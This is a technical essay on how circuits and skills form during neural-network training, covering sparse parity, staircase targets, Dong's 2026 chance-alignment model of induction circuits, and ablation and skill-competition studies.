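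The puzzle about useless parts concerns how a working circuit first appears. Tests of how a circuit forms should therefore date it from the first working version, even if none of the original heads are still part of the circuit at the end of training. Tracing only the finished model's heads back through training leaves out the heads that made up the circuit earlier, which can make formation look later and more gradual than it was.

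An induction head that forms later learns under easier conditions, because the previous-token signal already exists and the rest of the network already uses the copied tokens. The new head can therefore improve predictions as soon as it begins to match. In the product model, a weight grows without a plateau once all its partners have reached full strength. Later heads, such as the OLMo head whose score rose from 1 to 56, are therefore good candidates for serial construction, even if the first working circuit formed in parallel. Their growth could be slow as well as smooth, because the existing heads have already removed much of the loss.

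## Sparse parity: a task where no single part helps

A previous-token head improves predictions in natural text by itself, and even on random tokens a network gains a little by learning to copy before it can match. Sparse parity offers no such early gains. Each input is a list of n random bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, so it is −1 if an odd number of those k bits are −1 and +1 otherwise. The network must learn from examples which k bits matter.

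Suppose the relevant bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃.

| Relevant bits that are −1 (the others are +1) | Label |
|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| Only x₁ | −1 |
| Only x₂ | −1 |
| Only x₃ | −1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | +1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | +1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | +1 |
| All three | −1 |

The label is +1 in two of the four rows where x₁ is +1, and in one of the two rows where x₁ and x₂ are both +1. Someone who knows only one or two of the relevant bits can therefore predict the label no better than chance. The algebra gives the same result. Since x₁² = x₂² = 1, multiplying the label by x₁ leaves x₂x₃, and multiplying it by x₁x₂ leaves x₃. Both of these average zero.

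Every wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, no matter how many of its bits are correct. Fifty bits form 19,600 possible triples, and a search that scores one triple at a time cannot distinguish a triple with two correct bits from one with none.

A few examples contain enough information to identify the triple, so the difficulty lies in the computation. Fifteen labels can form 32,768 patterns, in principle enough to single out one triple. With the bits written as 0 and 1, parity becomes a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, needs only about n examples. But this method fails if some of the labels are wrong.

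### Evidence against guessing

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on sparse parity, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with unusual activation functions such as a sine wave, small transformers, and networks that multiply k weighted sums of the input. The main tasks had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered, and every training step used new examples. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps, though the transformers and the narrowest networks did so only with larger batches. In most networks, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose abruptly.

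Learning time grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, and more steeply for larger n. A random search over the weights would scale much worse, because the chance that random weights lie near a solution shrinks exponentially with n. For 50 bits, 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, whereas 50³ is 125,000. However, a random search over sets of k bits would also take time of about nᵏ, so the growth rate alone doesn't rule out guessing.

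The spread of learning times is better evidence. If each step tested one of the 19,600 triples at random, about 5 per cent of runs would succeed within the first 1,000 steps. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues found none that finished much sooner than the median. They also ran the reshuffling test. Runs with the same initial weights but different random examples took similar times, while runs with different initial weights varied much more, which supports amplification.

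If each neuron searches at random, independently of the others, wider networks should also learn proportionally faster. But in networks of up to 3 million neurons, extra width soon stopped reducing the typical learning time and mainly prevented very slow runs. These experiments used networks without attention, so transformers' learning times on parity tasks need to be tested separately.

### The Fourier gap

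Training can find the relevant bits without guessing because the very first gradient is already larger on their weights. Consider a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. It outputs the sum of the bits if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Let the loss be −y times the output, where y is the label. Gradient descent then pushes the weight wᵢ by an amount proportional to the average, over all inputs, of

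y·xᵢ × (1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > 0, otherwise 0)

Suppose two of 51 bits matter, so y = x₁x₂. For the relevant weight w₁, y·x₁ is x₂. When the sum of all the bits is positive, each bit is more likely to be +1 than −1, so the average is positive, at about 0.056. For an irrelevant weight such as w₃, y·x₃ is x₁x₂x₃. We can infer much less about a product of three bits from a positive sum, and the average is about 0.001 in magnitude, 49 times smaller.

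The same reasoning works for more bits. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. The longer product correlates more weakly with the sign of the sum. These correlations are Fourier coefficients, so Barak and colleagues call the difference in their sizes a Fourier gap.

With k relevant bits among n, the gap between the average push on a relevant weight and on an irrelevant one shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). With four relevant bits among 51, the average push is about 0.001 on a relevant weight and about 0.00007 on an irrelevant one. The push from any single example is +1, −1 or 0, so most of it is noise. It takes about 160 examples to average the noise down to the size of the signal for two relevant bits, and about 380,000 for four.

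This neuron fails if k is odd. Flipping every bit reverses the sign of the sum but doesn't change the product of an even number of bits, so the sign and the product are uncorrelated and neither kind of weight receives a push. A three-bit parity therefore needs a bias, a constant added to the sum, to break the symmetry.

This is consistent with the table of three bits. A strict subset of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the parity, but the neuron starts with all of them among its inputs, weighted as strongly as the irrelevant ones. Training pushes each relevant weight because the neuron already responds to the other relevant bits. Similarly, two heads with a strength of 0.1 strengthen each other even though neither is useful alone.

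This link is exact in the networks that multiply k weighted sums. If the bits fall into k groups with one relevant bit in each, and each sum covers one group, the average gradient is proportional to the product of the other relevant weights for a relevant weight and zero for an irrelevant one. This is the model of multiplied weights, except that accuracy also depends on whether the relevant weights can outweigh the many irrelevant ones. Under these equations, with 400 bits in four groups and all weights starting at 1, the error stays above 49 per cent for 96 per cent of the time it takes to reach zero. Barak and colleagues proved that for three or more groups this share approaches 100 per cent as the groups grow, even without gradient noise.

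Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks covers only even k, special initial weights of +1 or −1, and batches of more than about nᵏ examples. A batch that large reveals the relevant bits in a single step. The experiments also succeeded with one example per step, which the proof does not explain.

One progress measure for this task is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose throughout the plateau, and the rise was clearly distinguishable from training on random labels. Accuracy improved only once the relevant weights had grown larger than the irrelevant ones. A progress measure is not strong evidence by itself, because even a program that tries every subset in a fixed order makes measurable progress in the number of subsets it has tried. The results on lucky runs and initial weights are better evidence about the mechanism.

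In wide networks whose activation function raised its input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the beginning, with no plateau. Barak and colleagues did not explain this exception, but it shows that the learning curve can be smooth even when a task gives no partial credit for subsets.

### A lower bound on the cost

Amplification does not make parity cheap. The usual way to prove this is the statistical-query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the average of some function of the input and label, and it receives the answer with an error of up to τ. One such function, with values between −1 and 1, can correlate noticeably with at most 1/τ² of the possible parities. A learner that asks T questions therefore needs

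T/τ² ≥ a constant × nᵏ

There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50. With an error of 0.1, each question can test at most 100 of these triples, so covering them all takes about 196 questions. With an error of 0.01, it takes two. But the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so each question needs about 100 examples in the first case and about 10,000 in the second. Both cases use roughly 20,000 examples in total.

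*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for networks. One neuron can identify any k-bit parity from a single round of measurements if the gradients are precise enough. At a fixed precision, a network of size proportional to n^(k−1) can do the same.

This bound applies to gradient descent when its gradients are not very accurate. The total work in the parity experiments was therefore close to the theoretical minimum for such methods, which is roughly the work of trying every subset. Training differs from guessing in that its work accumulates in the weights.

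Gradient descent can beat the bound if its gradients are accurate enough and the network is designed to do so. Barak and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random to check that ordinary networks don't beat it by implementing Gaussian elimination. Networks with 100 neurons still learned a three-bit parity among 50 bits with 49 per cent of the labels flipped, which would have made Gaussian elimination fail.

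### Staircases and leaps

Changing the target from the product x₁x₂x₃ to the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ restores partial credit. The table gives the lowest mean squared error the network can reach with some of the bits.

| Bits used | Error for x₁x₂x₃ | Error for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 0 |

The second target is a staircase, in which each new bit lowers the error once the network has learned the earlier ones. Learning x₂ alone does not lower the error, but once a neuron responds strongly to x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a clear gradient on the weight for x₂.

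Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which targets a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to the number of input bits, d. The target's terms must have an order in which each one introduces at most one new bit. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ doesn't meet this condition because its second term introduces two. In the limit of many input bits, the weights for x₂ and x₃ effectively start at zero, and the gradient on each is proportional to the other weight, so both stay at zero. The same thing happens in a product of two weights that both start at exactly zero.

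The condition is necessary and almost sufficient. Some symmetric targets, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, satisfy it and still fail, but these failures disappear if the coefficients are slightly unequal. The theorems assume very wide networks, new examples at every step, and a fixed number of relevant bits while d grows. The main proof of sufficiency also assumes that the layers are trained one at a time and that the activation function has a degree of 2²⁴ (almost 17 million) for only three relevant bits. Much more ordinary activation functions are enough for simple staircases like the one in the table. In a simulation with 100 input bits, a network learned the terms of a four-step staircase in order of length.

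Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) defined the leap in *SGD learning on neural networks* to cover targets that introduce several bits at once. The leap is the largest number of new bits in any one term when the terms are in the most favourable order. A parity of k bits has a leap of k, and a staircase has a leap of 1. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that training on new examples takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. The table applies this to six relevant bits among 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

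| Target | Leap | Steps grow as | Size for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10,000,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 100 |

Adding one intermediate term reduces the computation required by a factor of a million, because it splits one search for six bits into two searches for three bits each. The total computation is then the sum of the two searches rather than their product.

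The conjecture remains unproved for inputs made of bits. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain targets with normally distributed inputs, in two-layer networks that train one layer at a time and keep their weights within set limits. They also proved that, when the inputs are bits, algorithms that only measure correlations with the label need at least about d^leap queries, but this bound does not strictly apply to training on one example at a time.

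An experiment closer to ordinary training used a target whose four terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits. The loss fell in separate drops, with a plateau before each. The network learned the groups of bits one after another, but it had to find the four or five new bits in each later group together. Networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects followed the same pattern, forming separate circuits one after another and the parts of each circuit together.

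### Using the same examples twice

These results assume that the network sees each example only once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) found that two steps on the same batch can be enough to learn targets that would otherwise take many more. In one case, the label was z³ − 3z, where z is a hidden direction among 5,000 normally distributed inputs. A network trained on new batches learned nothing about the direction, whereas one that reused the same 15,000 examples picked it up in the second step.

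In this case, the label is uncorrelated with z, but the label's cube is correlated with it. After the first step, the network's response to each example depends on that example's label. The second gradient therefore contains a transformed version of the label, which can reveal directions that the original label does not. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how little reusing examples could help.

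The shortcut probably doesn't work for parity. A parity label takes only two values, so any transformation just shifts and rescales it, leaving it uncorrelated with any single bit. Dandi and colleagues proved that if no transformation reveals a direction, a network can't learn it in any fixed number of steps, but their proof covers normally distributed inputs, not bits. Reusing examples does reduce the number needed to learn parity. Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same set of far fewer than nᵏ examples, and some networks grokked.

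### A few neurons take over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) investigated which neurons are responsible for the late improvement. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons to compute the parity of three bits out of 40, using weight decay and only 1,000 training examples. The networks grokked, with accuracy on new examples jumping from chance to 100 per cent.

At several points in training, Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that gave the same predictions as the full network, removing those with the smallest input weights first. This set shrank sharply at the jump, ending with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons can compute a three-bit parity if each detects one of the eight combinations in the first table, and a variant of this solution uses six. The researchers suggested that the networks had learned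 something like this, although a solution with four neurons also exists.

The neurons that ended up in the small set had about the same average weight size as the others until just before the jump. Then their weights grew rapidly while the rest slowly decayed. The researchers chose these neurons for their large final weights, so some growth was expected. The timing of the growth is more informative, as is the finding that these neurons were largely inactive while the network relied on memorised answers.

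The late growth can be consistent with steady hidden progress, because overall weight size is a poor measure of early progress on this task. If a neuron has 40 equal weights and the three relevant ones double, their overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) rises by only 11 per cent. The neuron could therefore become much better aligned with the relevant bits before its overall size grew noticeably. Merrill and colleagues believe that the growth causes the jump, but they did not test this by preventing the growth.

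The proposed eight-neuron circuit also shows that whether a part helps on its own depends on how the circuit is divided into parts. Knowing a single bit doesn't improve accuracy, but a neuron that detects one combination of all three bits does. For example, a network that predicts +1 when all three bits are +1, and −1 otherwise, is right for five of the eight combinations. Such neurons could form one after another, even though the connections within each must develop together. Barak and colleagues found that different neurons learned the relevant bits at different times, and that some of the networks' accuracy curves rose in steps.

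### An easier task first

A model can learn a part from a related task even when the target task does not reward that part on its own. *Easing Optimization Paths* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2025) tested this on sparse modular addition. A one-layer transformer read a sequence of numbers and had to give the sum of the first five modulo p, ignoring the rest. For p = 2, this is five-bit parity.

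With p = 4, sequences of 12 numbers and 2,048 training examples, networks memorised the examples and failed on new ones. There are 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences, but only 1,024 combinations of the five numbers that matter. A random sample of 2,048 would contain about 86 per cent of those combinations, so the examples were nearly enough for a network that already ignored the other seven positions.

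Training on parity for 3,000 epochs and then on p = 4 for another 7,000 produced networks that generalised. To see what the first task had contributed, Odonnat and colleagues examined a version with two-dimensional internal vectors. After the parity stage, the output of its attention layer formed six clusters, one for each possible number of ones among the first five positions, and the rest of the network converted this count into odd or even. After the second stage there were 16 clusters, one for each possible sum from 0 to 15. The network had kept a part that selects and adds the right positions and extended it to larger numbers.

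Knowing only some of the five positions doesn't help in the parity stage, but the search is small because there are only 792 ways to choose five positions from 12. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the positions from that of knowing how to count, and the successful networks also saw parity examples that the others did not. The researchers found a high loss barrier on the straight line between the memorising and generalising solutions. They thought this explained why training from scratch got stuck, but there might be a curved path around the barrier.

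### When parts can form in series

A circuit that computes its output in steps does not have to form one step at a time. Four-bit parity is the product of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, so a programmer might compute the two pairs first and then combine them. But learning either pair alone does not help a network predict the label, because neither pair correlates with it. Barak and colleagues tested this with three-layer networks whose neurons square their input, which lets each hidden layer combine only two bits. Training the first layer separately cannot work because its average gradient is zero. When they trained all the layers together, all ten runs of each task succeeded within 20,000 training steps, even with only two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

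The same obstacle is much larger in a parity of all n bits. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses a tree-shaped network that combines bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. It proves that no false minimum of the smallest possible weight size blocks the way to the solution. Yet from a certain half-learned state, every path that lowers the loss has order at least n/2. The loss surface there is roughly as flat as it is for a product of n/2 weights near zero, so learning half of the circuit does not make the other half easy to find.

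Training can build a circuit one part at a time only if some smaller set of parts already lowers the loss and each added part lowers it further. These early reductions can come from a different computation than the full circuit's. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, for example, has a leap of only 1, because each bit helps predict the target on its own before the network learns their product. The previous-token head is similarly useful on its own in natural text.

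Unbalanced data can also reward a partial solution. If x₃ is +1 in 75 per cent of inputs instead of 50, a network that uses only x₁ and x₂ can predict x₁x₂ and be right 75 per cent of the time. If x₂ has the same imbalance, even x₁ alone gives an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. Sparse parity's complete lack of partial credit depends on perfectly balanced, independent bits, which are rare in natural data.

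When no part helps on its own, the missing parts have to develop together, and each additional part multiplies the training time by roughly the number of candidates. But finding the parts one at a time does not always make the whole circuit easy to learn. The staircase results assume a small, fixed number of relevant bits. Abbe and colleagues point out that a target could contain separate terms that reveal many relevant bits, plus the product of a large subset of those bits. Training would find the bits quickly but might still take very long to learn the product.

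## Counting missing parts: a 2026 test of formation by chance

Barak and colleagues concluded that networks learn sparse parity by steady amplification, even though no subset of the relevant bits helps. Dong's *The Kinetics of Training*, from July 2026, studies circuits with the same property in transformers, but holds that the slowest step is a chance alignment of all the missing parts. Dong's full formula for the rate of formation is

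rate = N × ν × σ × e^(−βK) − D

N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as heads that do not yet have a function. ν is the number of attempts per unit of time, σ is the push from the training data, and D is the rate at which training breaks up the circuit. K is the number of parts that still have to align, and β is the penalty for each.

If noise of strength ε aligns one part in a given attempt with probability e^(−s/ε), where s measures how hard the part is to align, then β equals s/ε.

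The rival account is accumulation, in which one part forms and stays in place while the next forms. Waiting times then add instead of multiplying, so three equally hard parts take three times as long as one.

The formula assumes that the parts align independently and that training "mixes", meaning it explores the plateau so thoroughly that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. Dong states that nobody has proved this for transformers and that a proof is beyond present mathematics. Dong's direct measurements don't establish the formula's shape either, because they cover only two to four parts. Over that range, an exponential, a power law and a straight line fit about equally well, with the straight line slightly ahead. The case for chance therefore depends on other experiments.

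### Starting with part of the circuit

In the main experiment, small transformers read a short window of random tokens and had to add the tokens at certain positions, wrapping around as in modular addition. A head that reads one of these positions is one part of the circuit. As in sparse parity, knowing all but one of the positions doesn't help.

Dong first trained each network in stages until it had a chosen number of finished parts, then switched to the full task and timed how long the rest took. These are the results with three parts missing, from 8 to 16 random seeds each:

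| Parts in the full circuit | Parts already in place | Median time to form the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4,550 steps |
| 4 | 1 | 6,225 steps |
| 5 | 2 | 5,412 steps |

The five-part circuit took only 1.19 times as long as the three-part one, so the wait apparently depends on how many parts are missing. If it depended on the size of the whole circuit, the gap should have been much larger, since times rose about 13-fold with circuit size when networks started with no parts. That rise also doesn't fit a process in which each part takes the same time to add, because five parts would then take only 2.5 times as long as two.

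The measurements are too rough, though, to rule out a moderate effect of circuit size, because the 95 per cent intervals for the three medians all include every value from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. Dong also had to adjust the procedure, because the finished parts decayed without practice on a copying task, but that practice sometimes slowed the new learning.

More fundamentally, amplification predicts the same result. In the model of multiplied weights, each finished part leaves one fewer factor to learn, so a product of five weights with two already finished behaves almost like a product of three. The experiment is evidence against accumulation and against the idea that difficulty depends on total size, but it can't distinguish chance alignment from parts that strengthen one another.

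The same is true of a further test, in which Dong widened the window. The narrowest window had five positions, and a five-part circuit used all of them. With one irrelevant position added, a further missing part multiplied the training time needed by 3.9 instead of 2.1. With two or more added, the networks ran out of training time. A random search would slow down in this way, but amplification in sparse parity also slows down when the input contains more irrelevant bits.

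### Regular and random waits

The spread of waiting times can distinguish between the two explanations. If formation is a rare chance event, the waits should follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Dong summarises the spread with a number κ, where the standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by √κ. A κ of 1 means that the waits are completely random, and a κ of 100 means that they typically vary by about 10 per cent.

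With 60 seeds per setting, κ was about 220 on the easiest tasks, so all the networks took nearly the same time. κ fell as the tasks became harder and levelled off at 1.2 and 1.3 in the two hardest settings, after Dong subtracted a fixed minimum delay. In those two settings, doubling the number of heads cut the waiting time by a factor of about 2.4, as one might expect if each head is a separate chance of success. Extra heads made no difference on easy tasks.

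These waits come from an earlier version of the task, which Dong later found networks had solved by a shortcut. Each answer was the sum of the tokens just before it. With three parts, 2, 5 and 1 give 8, and then 5, 1 and 8 give 14. But 14 is also twice 8 minus 2, so a network that has just seen one correct sum can compute the next from two tokens, no matter how many tokens the rule adds.

Dong tested the networks at positions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Those trained on sums of four tokens were right 1.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The shortcut also explained why formation times had stopped rising with the number of parts, falling from 1,738 steps for three parts to 962 for six. Dong withdrew this task's estimate of how much time each part adds to formation, and kept the finding about random waits but no longer tied it to a number of parts.

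Random waits across seeds don't prove that chance acts during training, because a new seed also changes the initial weights, which can shift the timing even without noise. An earlier experiment of Dong's gives stronger evidence that gradient noise can make the timing random. In that experiment, κ was about 80 when every step used all the training data and close to 1 when each step used a small sample.

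The timing in other experiments mostly did not fit formation by chance. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings and different seeds on an artificial language in which stretches of text recur. The models learned to continue the repeated stretches after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, so the longest wait was 1.31 times the shortest. If the waits had been exponentially distributed, the longest of 30 would typically have been more than a hundred times the shortest.

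*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports similarly regular timing for grokking. Across ten settings with five seeds each, the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8 per cent of the mean. It reached 18 per cent in a setting where networks barely grokked within the time allowed. This resembles Dong's pattern, in which timing varies more as learning gets harder, but 18 per cent is still far below the 100 per cent expected of a memoryless process.

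Baherwani, Chen and colleagues reported much less regular timing in language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They examined ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the right answer became the model's top prediction at widely different training steps, and in some of the smaller models it never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. "Randomly" in the title means that the timing differs between seeds, which could reflect luck in the initial weights as much as during training.

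### When noise decides the timing

Dong accepts that amplification explains the regular waits and proposes that batch size and task difficulty determine which mechanism dominates. If the batch is large or the task is easy, the gradient's consistent signal towards the right parts stands out from the noise, and training amplifies it. When a small batch is combined with a hard task, the noise hides the signal, and the circuit forms only after a favourable random fluctuation. Dong's networks, trained on batches of 64 examples, showed both patterns as the difficulty increased.

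This is a sensible way to reconcile the results, but the deciding condition can't be whether the signal stands out in a single batch. In sparse parity, the signal needs a batch of about nᵏ examples to stand out. The reshuffling test by Barak and colleagues used batches of 128, smaller than nᵏ for all but the smallest of their main tasks, yet the initial weights still largely determined the learning time. Many small steps can have the same effect as one large batch, so the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, must matter too.

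In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied noise-driven learning in a small linear network where a barrier does exist. They created the barrier with a penalty on large weights. It separated a state in which the network had learned one of two features in the data from a state in which it had learned both. A network that started in the first state stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the second feature.

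The escape time rose exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate, though Ersoy and Wiesner varied only the learning rate. Particles that escape over a barrier by random motion follow the same law. But a network with ordinary random initial weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, because it never entered the trap. Noise can therefore control the timing if training gets stuck behind a barrier, but this result doesn't show whether circuits in language models usually form behind one.

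Some of Dong's own results make such a barrier less plausible. Dong tested ordinary sources of randomness in training, including small batches and dropout, and found that none behaves like heat, which shakes a physical system equally in all directions whatever its state. Gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions and fades where the gradients fade. In Pythia models that were able to form the circuit, a higher learning rate simply made everything happen sooner.

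The effect of adding heads is weaker evidence for formation by chance than it seems. Baherwani and colleagues found that transformers with more heads reached a lower loss on artificial tasks, and suggested that each head searches separately for the right pattern. But extra heads also shortened the plateaus in Zhang and colleagues' simulations of linear attention, where only the starting weights mattered and there was no search by chance.

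### Dating a circuit from its first part

Dong's formula also implies that we can predict how long a circuit will take to form from how long its first part takes. Each additional part should multiply the time by e^β.

Dong used five Pythia models to measure the ratio between the training step at which the whole induction circuit forms and the step at which its previous-token head forms. The ratio was 1.241, so a head that formed at step 800 would put the circuit at about step 990. Dong then applied the same ratio to six other Pythia models. All six predictions fell within the 25 per cent margin set in advance, with a median error of 5 per cent. OLMo 1B, from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244. Predictions based on an attention score taken at step 512, before any of the models could do induction, had a median error of 12.8 per cent.

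The Pythia test is easier than it sounds. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and later ones are 1,000 steps apart, so any more exact date depends on interpolation. Howe also found that induction appeared in the same gap between checkpoints in all five Pythia models examined, so a forecast that repeated the usual date might have done well too. In a comparison by Dong, however, predictions from random heads had an error of 42.5 per cent, against 8.7 per cent for the previous-token head.

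No one seems to have published a replication of the missing-parts experiment or a direct reply to it. The closest independent check is Howe's work, which tests the clock on many runs with closely spaced measurements. The 30 small transformers formed their circuits in almost the same order as they formed their previous-token heads. The loss curve predicted this order equally well, but only about 50 steps before the circuit formed, compared with about 975 steps for the previous-token head. Over 80 runs in various settings, the circuit typically formed at 1.19 times the training step at which its first sign appeared, which is close to Dong's ratio.

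The formation of the previous-token head predicts when the rest of the circuit will form, but more precisely than the chance theory would lead us to expect. If the rest formed through a memoryless chance event, after an average wait of 975 steps, only about 11 per cent of runs would complete the circuit between 825 and 1,125 steps after the head. Howe used half of the 30 runs to set a window about 300 steps wide, and all of the other 15 fell inside it. In these networks, the rest of the circuit forms a fairly fixed number of steps after the first part.

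The learning rate raises a related problem. β is s/ε, and under plain gradient descent the noise strength ε is proportional to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate should therefore double β and raise a ratio of 1.19 to about 1.42. Howe's 80 runs included some at half and at double the usual learning rate, but the ratio stayed between 1.11 and 1.35 in all of them. A process with no barrier that follows the same path at different speeds would produce this result.

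Dong's estimate of β in real models, about 0.23, supports the same conclusion. At that value, each additional part makes the wait only 1.26 times as long, compared with at least 11 times in the artificial task without partial credit or shortcuts. The 1.26 figure implies a probability of about four in five that an attempt to add another part succeeds. A blind search through a language model's heads would be unlikely to succeed that often, so something must already be guiding the parts towards each other. Dong justifies using a single β mainly by showing that it roughly fits both the induction circuit and a four-part circuit for completing names, but made this comparison after seeing the results.

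Such a clock can also give a false alarm if the circuit never forms. Howe built a second artificial language in which knowing the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, as it does in natural text, and then removed the repetition that makes induction useful. The previous-token head formed in all ten runs, but no induction circuit followed. Requiring both the head and an early improvement in copying eliminated these false alarms.

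### What ablation can show

Dong's other main argument against partial credit comes from removing parts of finished circuits. Dong tested seven abilities, including copying, counting and subject–verb agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million weights, at checkpoints from 1,000 to 16,000 training steps. In 32 combinations of model, checkpoint and ability, at least two attention heads were individually necessary. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, while removing another head at random left all of it.

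Dong compared this with a simple form of partial credit in which every part contributes an equal share. Losing one part out of two would leave 50 per cent of the ability, and losing one out of six would leave 83 per cent. All 32 results fell below the predicted level, and 22 met a stricter standard, set in advance, of no more than 25 per cent of the ability remaining.

The way heads are selected favours this outcome. A head counts as a part only if removing it does serious damage, so the comparison leaves out heads that make small, separate contributions. The result also depends on when in training the test is run. By the end of training, the larger models relied on several interchangeable heads for copying, and removing any one of them left accuracy at 95 per cent.

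Even a perfect result would show only that the finished circuit needs all its parts. An arch falls if one stone is removed, yet builders lay the stones one at a time on a temporary support. Weights that are multiplied together would also pass Dong's test, even though gradient descent strengthens them together. Changing the strength of a part while the circuit is forming would give better evidence. Dong tried this four times with the previous-token head, but other heads that did the same job confounded every attempt.

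Baherwani and colleagues intervened closer to the moment of formation. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint at which a model could do a task into the checkpoint just before it. This produced most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network could already use those patterns. The probability of the right answer also rose as they inserted more heads. Having only some of the parts therefore seems to help, although some of the heads may have been duplicates. The experiment also covers only the last interval before the ability appeared.

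Howe's control runs give more direct evidence about the early stages. In the simpler artificial language, the previous-token head did not form in any of the ten networks trained without repetition. It also did not form in five one-layer networks trained with repetition, which could not build an induction circuit. The head apparently had no use outside induction. Yet in two-layer networks trained with repetition, it formed about 975 steps before the ability appeared. Most likely, a faint version of the induction head was already using its output, so that strengthening the previous-token head reduced the loss slightly. If so, an incomplete circuit can be useful, at least for induction, and the gradient could build on it long before the ability was visible.

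## Several skills in one network: the order in which they are learned

A language model learns many circuits in the same weights. One skill may appear after another because it uses the other's output, because the two compete during training, or because it is rarer in the data, and the order alone is not enough to tell which.

### Adding numbers digit by digit

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, with new random numbers at every step. The answer has six digits, counting a possible leading zero, and the network predicts each digit as a separate token. The average loss fell in several small bumps. When the loss for each digit was plotted separately, each had its own phase change. The loss for one digit began to drop around step 150 and the loss for another around step 270, but the second drop is invisible in the average because the first was still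 finishing.

Computing even one digit of a sum can require more than one skill. To get the tens digit right, a network must add the two tens digits and include any carry from the ones digits. The ones digits produce a carry in 45 of their 100 possible pairs, so a network that adds the tens digits correctly but never carries gets the tens digit right 55 per cent of the time.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated these skills in three-digit addition. Grouping predictions whose losses fell at similar times recovered the digit positions but not carrying. They then split each prediction's loss according to the directions in which the weights had moved. Between two checkpoints, movement along a direction b changes the loss by approximately

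(b · ∇L)(b · Δθ)

where ∇L is the gradient and Δθ is the total change in the weights. (The full method adds a correction for curvature.) Grouping these partial loss curves recovered carrying as well. The method assumes that a skill corresponds to a fixed direction throughout training, which may not hold in general, but here it found a skill that the ordinary loss curves had hidden.

### Competition between skills

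In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two independent sparse parity tasks, with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, even though its gradient was ten times weaker. The network began to learn it rapidly only after it had finished learning the common task. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

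They explain it with three models, each simpler than the last. In the Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of weights, and the skill's level is how far the weights have moved in that direction. The directions are at right angles, so progress in one skill doesn't directly change another. Under plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn a skill is then roughly inversely proportional to its frequency.

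The result changes with SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether to move it up or down. At first, the common skill has the larger gradient, which determines the direction of almost all these moves. As the network masters that skill, the skill's gradient shrinks, and the rare skill's gradient starts to determine the directions instead. The network then learns the rare skill at full speed, so however rare the skill is, learning it takes at most about twice as long as learning the common one. Adam's behaviour in this model lies between this result and the previous one.

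The Resource model leaves out the individual weights. If uᵢ is the share of skill i that the network has yet to learn and pᵢ is the skill's frequency, then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

Here η sets the overall speed, and N₀ represents effort that benefits no skill, such as movement caused by gradient noise. The skills compete because they share the denominator. With N₀ = 0, the total left to learn falls at a constant rate, so learning ten skills takes ten times as long as learning one.

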